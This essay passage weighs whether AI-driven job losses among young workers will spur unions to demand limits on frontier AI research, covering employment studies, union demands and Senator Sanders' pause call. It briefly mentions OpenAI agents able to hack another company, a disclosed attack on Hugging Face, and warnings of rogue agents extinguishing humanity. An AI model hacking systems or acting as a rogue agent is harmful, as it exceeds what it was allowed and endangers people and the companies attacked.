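As evidence that automation may already be under way, Sterri and Skjelbred cite *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which reports a 16 per cent relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. The paper's August 2026 revision, which uses payroll records covering millions of workers, puts the gap at 19 per cent. These occupations therefore employ 81 young workers for every 100 they would employ if they had kept pace with less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

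The cause is disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain from 2022, but central banks in both countries were raising interest rates quickly that year.

Even if AI is the only cause, this is the kind of slow change that Sterri and Skjelbred think will not produce a movement. Graduates who can't find work have no colleagues to strike with and may never know that AI is doing the work instead. Future job losses may not be sudden either. The investment bank Goldman Sachs has estimated that AI could displace about 7 per cent of American workers within ten years. Spread evenly, that is 0.7 per cent a year, less than the roughly 1 per cent of workers whom American employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss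 every month.

The delay matters because dangerous AI might arrive first. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will stop paying for AI development unless companies can sell useful products along the way, so automation should come before the most dangerous models. The evidence so far gives this little support. By July 2026 OpenAI had agents that could hack into another company, but payroll records up to that June showed no general loss of jobs. Investors may pay for years of research because they expect automation later.

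### What unions want

American unions are already campaigning on AI. Liz Shuler leads the AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions with nearly 15 million members, and in April 2026 she called AI the biggest threat to working people in our lifetime. However, Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026) also quotes her saying that labour is "not anti-technology". Her demands mostly concern how employers use AI.

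| Demand | Who made it | Would it restrict frontier research? |
|---|---|---|
| People, not machines, decide on hiring, firing and pay | 95 per cent of workers in an AFL-CIO survey | No |
| Limits on surveillance and a say for workers in how employers use AI | AFL-CIO | No |
| Stronger collective bargaining and unemployment insurance | Economic Policy Institute and AFL-CIO Tech Institute | No |
| A halt to building data centres | Senator Bernie Sanders | Indirectly, by limiting computing power |
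| A pause in AI development until there are adequate safety nets | Senator Bernie Sanders | Yes, but only until then |

The proposals in the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* and its companion paper on unemployment insurance would soften the shock of mass job losses, and Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that softening it might prevent a revolt. Unions exist to protect their members, so they are unlikely to give up such protections to make their members angrier.

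Sanders comes closer to asking for a research ban. Union leaders appeared with him in April when he renewed his call for a pause, according to Futurism's *Unions Attack AI for Menacing Human Jobs*. But in June, Shuler confirmed to Mueller, in *AFL-CIO skeptical of government AI stake*, that she would not support a moratorium on data centres. Construction unions want the work of building them. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers as increasingly on opposite sides. Voters passed local measures against data centres in November 2026, but a company can often build elsewhere.

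Winning only the workplace demands could even be dangerous, by Sterri and Skjelbred's own reasoning. They warn against banning the deployment of AI without banning research, because investors could fund more powerful systems while waiting for the ban to end. Companies would then release those systems all at once, knowing less about how they behave and causing a bigger shock to employment. The unions' current demands are much milder than a deployment ban, but they also leave research unrestricted, so a company could obey every workplace rule and still train a more dangerous model.

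Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, went further in September 2026, saying that warnings of rogue AI agents extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. Her union has taken $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so she was not simply repeating what its donors wanted to hear. But she was talking about rogue agents, not lost jobs, and she spoke two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.
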